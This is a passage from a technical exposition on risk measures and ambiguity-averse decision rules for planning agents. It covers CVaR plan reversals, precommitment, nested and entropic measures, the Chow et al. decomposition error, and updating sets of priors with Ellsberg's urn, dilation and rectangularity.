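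If the set of priors is too wide, maxmin becomes far too cautious. Suppose an option pays $100 under nine of ten models and nothing under the tenth, and the alternative is a sure $1. A maxmin agent takes the dollar, while a smooth agent with equal weights, linear utility and a = 0.03 per dollar values the option at about $64. If some prior in the set predicts the same disaster under every option, maxmin may give no guidance, because every option has the same lowest value. If the set is too narrow, maxmin gives no protection against a model that the designer left out. Neither does the smooth rule, which in effect gives the missing model zero weight.

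Hansen and Sargent therefore recommend examining the worst-case prior. Under fairly general conditions, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with this prior would make the same choice as the cautious agent. They illustrate this with an agent that must decide from data which of two statistical models is correct. An expected-utility maximiser sets its threshold for evidence according to the baseline weights. As caution becomes extreme, the threshold moves to the point where the agent expects to do equally well under either model, and it no longer depends on the baseline weights.

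The worst-case prior changes with the utility function and the available options, so it is not a statement of belief, but it can expose a bad parameter. At α = 0.01, an entropic agent offered $1,000 if a fair coin lands heads acts as though the chance of heads were about 1 in 22,000. Few designers would defend that figure, and most would need a much smaller α for stakes of this size.

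## Why risk measures can reverse an agent's plan, and how to prevent it

An agent that ranks plans by CVaR can choose one at the start and later refuse to carry it out, even though it knew all the odds and nothing unexpected happened. This reversal can occur in the two-branch coin example, where tails pays 20 and heads offers a choice between a sure 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10.

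### How the reversal happens

Let q = 0.5, so that the agent scores each plan by the average of its worst half of cases. Before the toss, the plan to gamble on heads pays 0 with probability 1/4, 10 with probability 1/4 and 20 with probability 1/2. Its worst half consists of the 0 and the 10, so its CVaR is 5. The plan to take the sure 4 on heads pays 4 throughout its worst half, so its CVaR is 4, and the agent plans to gamble. If the coin lands on heads, the agent applies the same rule to the remaining outcomes. The worst half of the gamble is now only the 0, so its CVaR is 0, and the agent prefers the sure 4.

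The agent reverses its plan because the worst half of all cases differs from the worst half of each branch. Heads pays less than tails whatever the agent does, so the worst half of all cases is the entire heads branch. Before the toss, the agent therefore averages over everything that can follow heads and rates the gamble at its expected value of 5. After heads, it considers only the worst half of that branch, which is a quarter of the original cases.

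A different q does not reliably help. Before the toss, the agent prefers the gamble at any q above 5/12, but after heads it prefers the gamble only if q is above 5/6. It reverses its plan at every level in between. Value at risk and rank-dependent utility can produce the same reversal:

| Rule | Gamble, before the toss | Sure 4, before the toss | Gamble, after heads | Sure 4, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
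| CVaR, q = 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| VaR, q = 0.3 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | 8.125 | 8 | 2.5 | 4 |

The trader from the earlier example could charge the CVaR agent almost 1 before the toss to swap the sure 4 for the gamble, and almost 4 after heads to swap back. That would leave the agent with about −1 on heads and 19 on tails.

### Why consistency requires a recursion

Let V_t(X) be the amount at which the agent values a payoff X at time t, given what it has learned by then. These valuations are time-consistent if the following holds for every pair of payoffs X and Y:

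if V_{t+1}(X) ≥ V_{t+1}(Y) in every case, then V_t(X) ≥ V_t(Y).

If the agent is certain today that it will value X at least as highly as Y tomorrow, it must also value X at least as highly as Y today.

This condition forces the agent to compute its valuations backwards, one stage at a time. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, give a short proof. Let Y be the amount V_{t+1}(X), which the agent will know tomorrow. Under translation invariance, and with nothing valued at zero, an amount that the agent already knows is worth exactly itself. So V_{t+1}(Y) = Y = V_{t+1}(X), and the agent will be indifferent between X and Y tomorrow. Time consistency then requires it to be indifferent today, which gives

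V_t(X) = V_t(V_{t+1}(X)).

The agent can replace everything after a branch with that branch's certainty equivalent. Conversely, any monotone measure that satisfies this equation is time-consistent. CVaR at q = 0.5 does not satisfy it. Replacing the gamble after heads with its later value of 0 leaves an even chance of 0 or 20. The CVaR of that gamble is 0, but the direct calculation gave 5.

*Dynamic coherent risk measures* (Riedel, 2004) showed that a consistent coherent measure is the worst conditional expectation of discounted future payoffs over a set of distributions that satisfies a consistency condition. The set behind CVaR does not satisfy this condition. At q = 0.5, no distribution in the set makes any outcome more than twice as likely as it is in the original model. One distribution in the set makes heads certain, and another makes the gamble certain to pay 0 once heads has come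 up, but no distribution in the set does both. The same kind of gap can make an agent with a set of priors inconsistent.

Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, turned the recursion into planning algorithms. With ρ for the one-step risk measure, the equation for a state s is

V_t(s) = max over a of ρ(r + V_{t+1}(s′)).

This is ordinary dynamic programming with ρ in place of the expected value. For problems without a final step, he also developed a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and proved that the method converges.

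The recursion can fail to prevent a reversal in one case, when plans tie. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) points out that an optimal plan can stop being optimal later if the one-step measures are not strictly monotone. Suppose the agent values everything by its worst possible payoff, which satisfies the recursion, and tails costs 5 instead of paying 20. Both plans are then worth −5 before the toss, so the agent may pick the gamble and regret it after heads, when the gamble is worth 0 and the alternative 4. Working backwards avoids this because the agent first decides what to do after heads.

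### Precommitment

An agent can keep CVaR as its objective if it precommits to the plan it chose at the start. In the coin example, it gambles after heads and gets the CVaR of 5. An agent that foresees its reversal but cannot precommit gets only the plan with the sure 4, so precommitting would raise its CVaR by 1.

Rudloff, Street and Valladão, in *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, interpret a policy as time-consistent exactly when the agent will actually carry out its planned future decisions, and they discuss a portfolio problem based on CVaR. By this definition, a machine that cannot depart from its policy is time-consistent whatever risk measure it uses. An investor who recalculates every month may depart from the original plan, in which case the CVaR computed at the start is for a plan the investor won't carry out.

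An agent that precommits is no longer consequentialist, because its choice after heads depends on the payoff on tails. If tails paid 2 instead of 20, the plan to gamble would have a CVaR of 1 and the plan to take the sure 4 would have a CVaR of 2, so the agent would take the 4 instead of gambling. Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, rules out this dependence by including consequentialism in the definition of time consistency.

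The agent also needs to know when its plan began. An agent switched on before the toss gambles after heads, while an identical agent switched on just after heads takes the 4. If an agent runs for months or restarts between tasks, the designer has to decide which moment counts as the start, because CVaR does not specify one.

### Remembering a target

The precommitted plan is hard to compute, because CVaR does not allow the agent to work backwards from state to state. A solution comes from the second formula for CVaR, written here with b for the variable:

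CVaR_q(X) = max over b of {b − E[(b − X)₊]/q}.

The shortfall (b − X)₊ is the amount by which X falls below b, or zero if X is at least b. For a fixed target b, the agent only has to minimise the mean of this shortfall. This is an expected-utility problem with utility −(b − x)₊, so the agent stays consistent as long as it remembers b.

In the coin example with b = 10, the plan to gamble falls short of b by 10 with probability 1/4, so it scores 10 − 2.5/0.5 = 5. The plan to take the sure 4 falls short by 6 with probability 1/2, so it scores 10 − 3/0.5 = 4. These scores are the two CVaRs from before. After heads, the gamble falls short by 5 on average and the sure payment by 6, so the agent still chooses the gamble.

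When rewards arrive along the way, the agent keeps track of y, the part of the target it has not yet collected. It solves

W_t(s, y) = min over a of E[W_{t+1}(s′, y − r)],

starting from W_T(s, y) = max(y, 0) at the end. Having done this for all targets, it picks the b that maximises b − W₀(s₀, b)/q, where s₀ is the starting state. If a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, the remaining target becomes (y − r)/γ at the next step, and the agent multiplies the later shortfall by γ.

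The extra variable can make the calculation much larger. If each of ten steps gives a reward of 0 or 1, there are at most 11 possible totals. If the first step gives 0 or 1, the second 0 or 2, the third 0 or 4, and so on up to 0 or 512 at the tenth, there are 1,024 possible totals, and each further step of this kind doubles the number. In practice, programmers compute W only on a grid of values for y.

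A remembered target also changes how the agent behaves after good or bad luck. Once the agent has secured the full target, further gains are worth nothing to it. If it is so far behind that no remaining option can exceed the target, minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising the expected payoff, so the agent stops being cautious. After heads with b = 10, for instance, it would choose an even chance of winning 10 or losing 1 over the sure 4, because the gamble's expected value is 4.5. This behaviour follows from applying CVaR to the total payoff, and any other method of precommitment has the same effect. It is a serious drawback if the designer wanted the agent to be careful when things are already going badly.

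### An error in a popular shortcut

Many researchers tried to avoid the open-ended variable y by tracking the risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. The idea comes from a valid formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy. Let p_s be the probability of reaching state s at the next step. Then

CVaR_q(X) = min over ζ of Σ ζ_s · CVaR_{qζ_s/p_s}(X | s),

where the weights ζ_s add up to one and none exceeds p_s/q. An imaginary adversary shifts weight towards the bad states, and the risk level in each state changes accordingly. In the coin example, the adversary puts all the weight on heads, so the level after heads is 0.5 · 1/0.5 = 1. At level 1, CVaR is the expected value, which explains why the gamble counted as 5 before the toss.

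In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues used this formula to search for the best policy by choosing the best action in each state at each risk level. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Hau, Delage and colleagues showed that this search can fail to find the best policy, however finely the programmer divides the risk levels. Their counterexample has one decision and q = 0.5. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2, it receives a reward of 10. In state 1, it can choose a reward of 0 or a bet that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6.

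If the agent accepts the bet, its payoff is −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The CVaR is (0.2 · (−50) + 0.3 · 10)/0.5 = −14. If it declines, the worst half of cases all pay 0, so the best achievable CVaR is 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The discrepancy arises from the order of the choices. The agent has to fix its policy before the adversary picks the weights that are worst for it. If the agent declines the bet, the adversary puts all the weight on state 1, and the agent gets 0. The algorithm reverses this order and lets the agent respond to the weights. When most of the weight is on state 1, the agent can accept the bet, which looks attractive at a high risk level, so the adversary does best to put only 0.6 there. Both actions in state 1 then have a value of 0, and the total is 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 10 = 4. Because the two actions tie, the algorithm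 may even return the policy of accepting the bet, which has a true CVaR of −14.

Hau and colleagues think that others missed the error because the formula works when the policy is fixed. They list several later algorithms that inherited the error, along with an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the error to an "evaluation gap" between the value the algorithm computes for a policy and the policy's actual CVaR. Methods that keep track of a target avoid this problem because they maximise over both b and policies, and two maximisations can be done in either order. For the same reason, a corrected version of the risk-level method works for value at risk.

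### Nesting the measure

A nested risk measure satisfies the recursion by construction. The agent applies CVaR to the last stage, replaces that stage with the result, applies CVaR to the stage before, and continues back to the start. In the coin example, the gamble after heads has a CVaR of 0 and the sure payment has a CVaR of 4, so the agent plans to take the payment. It values the whole plan at 4, the CVaR of an even chance of 4 or 20. The agent never reverses its choice, and it needs no memory beyond the current state.

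However, applying CVaR at every stage compounds the caution. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin ten times and receives 1 for each head. At q = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes of each toss is tails, so every stage is worth 0 and so is the total. The agent values the ten tosses as if they were certain to all land tails, which has a probability of 1/1,024. Applying CVaR once to the total number of heads, at the same level, gives about 3.77.

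A single use of CVaR at q = 0.5 lets the adversary make an outcome at most twice as likely, while ten nested uses let it make a path up to 2¹⁰ times as likely. Over n tosses, the gap between the expected value and nested CVaR is proportional to n, but the gap for CVaR of the total grows only with the square root of n. With 100 tosses, nested CVaR is still 0, while CVaR of the total is about 46.

A designer can compensate by using a milder level at each stage. For ten tosses, a level of about 0.80 per stage gives the same 3.77, but for 100 tosses the matching level is about 0.93. The right level depends on the number of stages, which may be an arbitrary feature of the model. With the same q, an agent that plans minute by minute is more cautious than one that plans hour by hour. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) also notes that a risk measure applied to the total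 is somewhat easier to motivate and interpret than a nested one.

Nesting also makes the agent care about when it learns things. The ten tosses are worth 3.77 if it sees only the final number of heads, because there is then a single stage, but 0 if it watches each toss. It would pay up to 3.77 not to watch, although watching changes neither its payoff nor any decision. Beiglböck and colleagues defend such measures, arguing that the timing of information is part of the risk and that two payoffs are equivalent only if both their distributions and their timing match. They show that, under a continuity condition, the time-consistent measures that assign equal risk to payoffs equivalent in this sense are exactly the nested ones that use a law-invariant measure at each stage. Caring about timing is reasonable for a bank, which must hold enough capital on every date and can get into trouble from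 early bad news. It is less convincing for an agent that cares only about the final total.

### The entropic measure

The entropic risk measure gives the same value whether the agent applies it once or stage by stage. If Z is what the agent learns along the way, then

Ent_α(Ent_α(X | Z)) = −(1/α) ln E[E[exp(−αX) | Z]] = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)] = Ent_α(X),

because the inner logarithm and the outer exponential cancel and the law of iterated expectations does the rest. In the coin example with α = 0.1, the agent prefers the sure 4 at both points. Before the toss, the plan with the sure 4 is worth 9.09 and the plan to gamble 8.92, and after heads the values are 4 and 3.80.

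The ten coin tosses show the difference from CVaR:

| Rule | Applied once to the total | Applied at every toss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 5 |
| CVaR, q = 0.8 | 4.45 | 3.75 |
| CVaR, q = 0.5 | 3.77 | 0 |
| Entropic, α = 1 | 3.80 | 3.80 |

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that no other family of law-invariant risk measures behaves this way. They assume a measure that is monotone and translation-invariant and gives the value 0 to a payoff of 0, with three further conditions:

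- Law invariance: at the start, the value depends only on the probabilities of the final payoffs.
- Time consistency: there are later valuations V_t for which V₀(X) = V₀(V_t(X)) for every payoff X.
- Relevance: a possible loss of any size and any positive probability makes the value negative.

The theorem also assumes that every step brings fresh randomness, such as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It therefore doesn't cover a world with only a handful of outcomes, where law invariance restricts a measure much less.

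Under these conditions, the measure must be entropic, with a parameter α that can be any real number or infinity. The limiting cases are the expected value (α = 0) and the worst possible payoff (α = ∞). Negative values of α describe an agent that seeks risk. The measure is convex only if α is zero or higher, and coherent only in the two limiting cases. A designer who wants a law-invariant, coherent and time-consistent measure must therefore choose between the expected value, which ignores risk, and the worst possible payoff.

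The theorem also applies when the agent uses different measures at different stages. No rule for later decisions gives valuations consistent with CVaR across all payoffs, except at q = 1 or in the worst-case limit.

The proof builds every payoff out of many small bets. The agent needs some sure amount η as compensation for a fair coin flip that wins or loses a tiny amount ε. A random walk whose steps are ±ε plus η is therefore always worth its current position. With a suitable stopping rule, the walk's final position can have almost any distribution, including one close to that of X. Law invariance then implies that X is worth about as much as the walk's starting point. The compensation for tiny bets therefore determines the value of every larger gamble, and this value is the one given by exponential utility with the matching α.

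Kupper and Schachermayer work with infinitely many steps, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that two periods are enough, so a designer cannot avoid the result by keeping the task short. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) contains the related result that shortfall risk measures are time-consistent only for a one-parameter family of loss functions. These measures set a bank's capital by limiting its expected loss after a loss function has weighted large losses.

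A second theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer does not assume translation invariance. It shows that a certainty equivalent that is law-invariant, time-consistent, continuous and strictly monotone must, under one mild technical condition, come from maximising expected utility for some increasing utility function. The square-root agent is an example. Rank-dependent utility with r(p) = p² meets the other requirements but is not expected utility, so it must violate time consistency, as it did in the coin example. A philosopher who defends risk-weighted utility for single choices therefore has to accept nesting, precommitment or occasional reversals when choices come in sequence.

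The entropic agent must also keep α constant. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that the entropic measure is not time-consistent if α varies with time or information. In the coin example, an agent with α = 0.05 before the toss prefers to gamble, by 10.70 to 10.44. If α rises to 0.1 after heads, the agent takes the sure 4 instead. If α can only fall over time, a weaker guarantee still holds: the agent never accepts a gamble today that it is certain to reject tomorrow.

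### Discounting

The rule about keeping α constant changes if the agent discounts the future. Suppose a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, with γ between 0 and 1. The total payoff is R₀ = r₀ + γR₁, where r₀ is the first reward and R₁ is the discounted total from the next step onwards, measured in that step's units. The entropic measure of the later part, given what the agent has learned by then, is

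Ent_α(γR₁ | Z) = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αγR₁) | Z] = γ · Ent_{αγ}(R₁ | Z).

The second equality only rewrites 1/α as γ/(αγ). Combining this with the recursion gives

Ent_α(R₀) = Ent_α(r₀ + γ · Ent_{αγ}(R₁ | Z)).

Discounting shrinks later stakes as seen from the start, and an entropic agent is less cautious about small stakes. To agree with its original ranking, the agent must therefore replace α with αγᵗ after t steps. CVaR doesn't need such an adjustment to q because it satisfies positive homogeneity.

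Suppose that the payoffs in the coin example arrive one step after the toss, with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Before the toss, the discounted payoff on tails is 10, and on heads the agent can choose a sure 2 or an even chance of 0 or 5. The plan to gamble is worth 5.35 and the plan to take the sure payment is worth 5.22. After heads, the payoffs are no longer discounted, so the choice is between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. If the agent correctly lowers α to 0.05, it values the gamble at 4.38 and keeps to its plan. If it leaves α at 0.1, it values the gamble at 3.80 and takes the sure 4 instead.

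The best action can now depend on the time as well as the state, because the agent is less risk-averse each time it returns to the same state. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) calls this dependence on time intrinsic to the problem and studies when the best policy eventually stops changing. A standard reinforcement-learning policy that takes only the current state as input cannot exactly follow a plan that changes over time.

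There is also a recursive version, which uses the same α at every step:

V(s) = max over a of {r + γ · Ent_α(V(s′))}.

According to *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025), this version always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, while applying the measure to the discounted total may lead to policies that are not time-consistent. The inconsistency arises because, as derived above, an agent that solves the problem again at a later step with the original α will get a different answer. But the recursive version does not measure the risk of the discounted total, and it is more cautious about distant gambles. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, an even chance of 0 or 10 after ten steps is worth 3.80 in that step's units under the recursive version, and 4.57 when the measure is applied to the discounted total.

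The choice matters most for rare disasters. In the earlier example, an entropic agent with α = 0.01 values a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2,000 at about −$619. If γ is 0.95 and the same risk arises after 100 steps, the consistent value of α has fallen to about 0.00006, and the agent values the risk at about −$0.002, close to its expected value. A designer who picks the entropic measure to guard against rare disasters would lose nearly all of that protection in a long task, unless the agent does not discount or uses the recursive version.

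### When a single policy counts as consistent

The results so far concern valuations that must agree over time about every pair of payoffs. Making a single policy look consistent is much easier. The usual principle is that later stages should not change the original policy. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call this principle "rather vague" because it doesn't specify which criterion the agent uses at each later stage.

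Shapiro and Li start from a law-invariant risk measure that is monotone, translation-invariant and positively homogeneous. For any policy to which no alternative is uniformly better, they construct conditional risk measures that make the policy optimal at every stage. The condition requires the policy, in every state, to do at least as well as each alternative in some set of outcomes with positive probability.

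For each alternative, the construction keeps only outcomes in which the chosen policy does at least as well, and measures how much worse the alternative does in them. It then takes the worst result over all such sets of outcomes. The chosen policy always scores zero, and no alternative can score better.

Suppose that after heads the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10, depending on a second coin. The construction can justify the gamble by using only the cases in which it pays 10 and beats the sure 4 by 6, or justify the sure 4 by using only the cases in which the gamble pays 0 and falls behind by 4. Either plan is therefore "time-consistent". So is a plan to accept a bet that wins 10 with probability one in a million and otherwise loses everything, since the sure 4 is not better when the bet wins.

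Shapiro and Li note that the constructed measures depend on the given policy and are not law-invariant. The result is mathematically correct, but it makes the consistency of a single policy a very weak property. Almost any policy, even a reckless one, is consistent under some criterion, so we can infer little from consistency about whether an agent is cautious or whether its designer would still endorse the plan later.

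Time consistency is informative if the designer fixes the later criteria before choosing the policy and uses them to rank every available option. Nested CVaR and the entropic measure meet this requirement. A remembered target b comes close. Its value depends on the original problem, but the agent then uses it to rank every continuation it might consider. Anyone who claims that an agent is time-consistent should therefore name the criterion it uses at later stages and explain where that criterion came from.

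## Updating a set of priors when evidence arrives

An agent that uses CVaR can reverse its plan even when it knows all the odds. An agent with a set of priors can reverse its plan because evidence changes the set, and the prior that was worst for an option before the evidence may not be the worst afterwards. A single piece of information about Ellsberg's urn is enough to show this.

As before, the chance of red is 1/3, the chance of black is an unknown x between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of yellow is 2/3 − x. Suppose that after the draw, someone tells the agent whether the ball is yellow. The agent uses maxmin with linear utility and must choose between bet III, which pays $100 on red or yellow, and bet IV, which pays $100 on black or yellow. Before the news, the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for bet III and 2/3 for bet IV, so the agent plans to take bet IV.

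If the ball is yellow, both bets win, so the choice between them matters only if it isn't. In that case, bet III wins only on red and bet IV only on black. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, Bayes' rule gives a chance of red of (1/3)/(1/3 + x), where x is the proportion of black balls in the urn. This is 1/3 if the urn has no yellow balls and 1 if it has no black ones, so the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case chance of winning is now 1/3 for bet III and 0 for bet IV, so the agent switches from bet IV to bet III.

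Bet IV becomes less attractive because yellow was a hedge. Before the news, fewer black balls meant more yellow ones, so the composition of the urn did not affect the chance of winning bet IV. Once yellow is ruled out, that chance depends entirely on the unknown number of black balls.

An agent that foresees this switch would pay up to $33.33 to avoid hearing the news. If it hears nothing, it takes bet IV, which it values at $66.67. If it hears the news, it will end up with bet III, which it values at $33.33 before the news arrives.

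### Updating every prior, or only the likeliest

The calculation above updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule. If E is the evidence, the new set contains P(· | E) for every old prior P except those that gave E zero probability.

Under maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in 1993, the agent keeps only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. The probability of "not yellow" is 1/3 + x, which is highest when the urn has no yellow balls. The agent therefore keeps only the prior with no yellow balls, under which the chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of black is 2/3. The table gives the worst-case chance of winning each bet.

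| | I (red) | II (black) | III (red or yellow) | IV (black or yellow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After "not yellow", updating every prior | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| After "not yellow", maximum likelihood | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Maximum-likelihood updating preserves the preference for IV over III but reverses the preference for I over II. No other rule can preserve both if the agent judges bets only by what can still happen, because once yellow is impossible, I and III are the same bet on red, and II and IV are the same bet on black. A compromise rule might keep every prior that gave the evidence at least some fraction k of the highest probability any prior gave it. The agent then reverses its choice between III and IV if k is below one half, reverses its choice between I and II if k is above one half, and is indifferent in both cases if k is exactly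 one half.

Agents using the two rules also learn at very different speeds. Suppose each prior in an agent's set assigns probability 1 to one composition of the urn. The agent draws 1,000 times, replacing the ball each time, and sees 400 black balls and 270 yellow ones. If it updates every prior, it still considers it possible that the urn has only one black ball, because that composition could have produced these draws, however improbably. If it uses maximum likelihood, it settles on about 36 black balls, which is sensible after 1,000 draws. But after only one draw that isn't yellow, an agent using maximum likelihood concludes that the urn has no yellow balls. If the next draw is yellow, the agent has no prior left that allows for it.

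Strzalecki (2013) notes in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion* that an agent facing a new urn in every period and seeing one draw from each cannot make inferences from one urn to the next.

### Dilation

Evidence can also widen a range of probabilities whichever way it turns out. Statisticians call this dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from another urn, which contains only black and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Let b be the chance of black. An observer reports only whether the results "match", meaning either heads with black or tails with yellow.

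A match has probability ½b + ½(1 − b) = ½, whatever b is. After a match, the chance of heads is ½b/½ = b, and after a mismatch it is 1 − b. The agent therefore goes from a chance of heads of exactly ½ to allowing any chance from 0 to 1, whichever report it receives. Maximum-likelihood updating does not narrow this range, because every prior gave each report the same probability.

A maxmin agent values a $100 bet on heads at $50 before the report and at nothing afterwards, whichever report it hears. If a dealer offers to buy the bet for $10, the agent refuses before the report but accepts after it. If it foresees this, it would pay up to $40 not to hear the report.

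The wider range is defensible, because the report ties the coin to the ball, and an agent that knows nothing about the ball now knows just as little about the coin. But this doesn't justify selling the bet, because an agent that sells after either report always ends up with $10 instead of a bet that wins $100 half the time.

Confidence can also fall in less contrived settings. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider model signals whose meaning is ambiguous. Such signals can lower an agent's confidence as well as raise it, and some ambiguity can remain no matter how many signals arrive.

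### Rectangular sets of priors

Consistency returns if the set of priors has the right structure, which Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, call rectangularity. Suppose the agent will learn whether an event E has occurred. Its set of priors is rectangular if, for any three priors m, p and p′ in the set, the set also contains

m(E) · p(· | E) + m(not E) · p′(· | not E).

The set must contain every prior that combines the chance of E from one prior in the set, the probabilities after E from another and the probabilities after "not E" from a third. If information arrives in several steps, this must hold at each step.

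This lets the agent work backwards. Under any one prior, the expected utility of a plan is m(E) times its expected utility after E, plus m(not E) times its expected utility after "not E". If the agent can choose the three parts separately, the lowest total uses the lowest value on each branch, so

V = min over m of {m(E) · V(E) + m(not E) · V(not E)}.

The worst case that the agent considers after the news is then the same one it used when making the plan.

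Epstein and Schneider study an agent that uses maxmin at every point and considers only what can still happen. They prove that this agent is time-consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates every prior by Bayes' rule. Time consistency therefore requires Bayes' rule here, much as it does for an agent that maximises expected utility.

Ellsberg's set is not rectangular when the agent learns whether the ball is yellow. The chance of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of red given "not yellow" also ranges from 1/3 to 1. In the original set, the same x determines both chances. A rectangular set must allow every combination of the two, so the chance of red, which is their product, ranges from 1/9 to 1.

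| Bet | Worst case, Ellsberg's set | Worst case, smallest rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| I (red) | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| II (black) | 0 | 0 |
| III (red or yellow) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| IV (black or yellow) | 2/3 | 0 |

The agent is now consistent, because it prefers III to IV both before and after the news. But it has lost the preference for IV over III that the urn was meant to illustrate. It also acts as if there might be as few as 10 red balls or as many as 90, although it knows that there are 30. It gets 10 by assuming that the urn has no black balls when it calculates the chance of yellow, but no yellow balls when it calculates the chance of red after "not yellow".

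Epstein and Schneider draw such sets inside a triangle in which each corner represents certainty of one colour. Ellsberg's set is a line segment, and the smallest rectangular set is a four-sided region with that segment as its diagonal. Their theorem assumes that every colour has a positive probability under every prior. This holds if the urn must contain at least one black and one yellow ball, and the chance of red in the rectangular set then ranges from about 0.12 to 0.96 instead.

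Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent first learns whether the ball is red, Ellsberg's original set is already rectangular. The chance of red is 1/3 under every prior, and if the ball is not red, the chance that it is black can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can then prefer I to II and IV to III without reversing either choice. A designer who wants to keep these preferences therefore has to know what the agent will learn and when.

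The construction is more natural when doubts at different steps are unrelated. Epstein and Schneider show that a designer can choose any range of probabilities for each single step, and that these choices determine exactly one rectangular set. Planners who are unsure of an environment's transition probabilities use the same idea. At the urn, however, one unknown number governs both steps, and treating them separately discards what the agent knows about how they are linked. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that time consistency may be limiting, but reply that without it, a theorist cannot predict behaviour without also specifying how the agent settles conflicts between its earlier and later preferences.

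### The smooth rule

The smooth rule, with its weighted priors and concave function φ, can produce the same reversal. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has φ(y) = ln(1 + y) and gives equal weight to every composition of the urn. Before the news, the agent values bet IV like a sure $66.67 and bet III like a sure $63.77. After "not yellow", if it applies Bayes' rule inside each prior and keeps the weights fixed, it values bet IV at about $39 and bet III at about $52. If it also updates the weights by Bayes' rule, the reversal remains, with bet IV valued at about $46 and bet III at about $48. The agent would pay up to about $2.90 to avoid the news, compared with $33.33 for the maxmin agent.

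Savochkin and colleagues ask when a smooth agent can be both time-consistent and consequentialist, if the news tells it which of two events has occurred. They assume that φ is strictly concave, and add some technical conditions on the weights. They find only three possibilities:

- The agent has no ambiguity about the chance of each event.
- The agent has no ambiguity left once it knows which event occurred.
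- φ is exponential, and the weights on the priors satisfy a further condition.

Exponential φ means constant absolute ambiguity aversion, so adding a sure amount to every payoff doesn't change the agent's choices. The further condition is more demanding than rectangularity. Let α be the chance of event E. A larger α gives the payoffs inside E more influence on the agent's total expected utility, and an exponential φ makes the agent more cautious about larger stakes. If its doubts about what happens inside E were the same for every α, its ranking of options inside E could change with α. The agent would then have no single ranking to keep when it learns that E has occurred.

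The weights have to cancel this effect exactly. In an example from Savochkin and colleagues, α is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal weight, and two outcomes are possible inside E. If α is 1/3, the first outcome has a conditional chance of 1/3 or 2/3, with equal weight. If α is 2/3, its conditional chance is 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, with weights of one quarter, one half and one quarter. The agent has less doubt about the chances inside E when E is more likely, by just enough to leave its ranking unchanged. The example is useful to economists who want a tractable model, but there is no obvious reason why an agent's evidence would lead to weights like these.

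A designer can instead apply the smooth rule at each stage, replacing each branch with its certainty equivalent, as Klibanoff and colleagues proposed in 2009. This guarantees consistency over time, but the resulting ranking of whole plans usually can't be reproduced by applying the smooth rule once, whatever the weights. Applying maxmin stage by stage, by contrast, is always equivalent to applying it once to a rectangular set of priors.

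### Wanting to know early

Working stage by stage can also give an agent a taste for early news that it cannot use. Strzalecki studies agents that compute

V_t = u(c_t) + β · I(V_{t+1}),

where c_t is the payoff at time t, β is a discount factor below 1, and I is a certainty equivalent for an ambiguity-averse rule. Suppose a bet X pays out two steps from now, and the agent can learn the result either one step from now or only when the bet pays. If it learns early, the bet is worth β · I(βX) to it now. If it learns late, the bet is worth β² · I(X). The agent prefers early news if I(βX) is greater than β · I(X).

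The two are equal for maxmin, because halving the stakes halves the value, but they differ for multiplier preferences, because the agent is less cautious about smaller stakes. For example, with θ = 100 and β = 0.5, a bet that pays $100 if an event with a baseline probability of one half occurs is worth about $10.95 now if the agent will learn the result early, and about $9.50 if it will learn late. The agent would therefore pay about $1.46 for news that changes none of its decisions.

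Strzalecki proves that maxmin, which includes expected utility as a special case, is the only rule in this class of ambiguity-averse preferences under which an agent is always indifferent to when news arrives. An agent with variational preferences, which include multiplier preferences, always prefers early news or is indifferent. The same is true of smooth preferences if the curvature of φ doesn't vary too much. Otherwise, the agent may prefer early news about some bets and late news about others.

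The rules also differ in how they treat luck that persists across periods. One plan tosses a coin every period and pays $1 on each head, while another tosses the coin once and pays either $1 in every period or nothing in any. A discounted expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them, and so is a maxmin agent. Under the other ambiguity-averse rules that economists commonly use, the agent prefers a new toss each period. A designer who tunes φ or θ to make an agent more cautious therefore also changes its preferences about learning outcomes early and about persistent luck.

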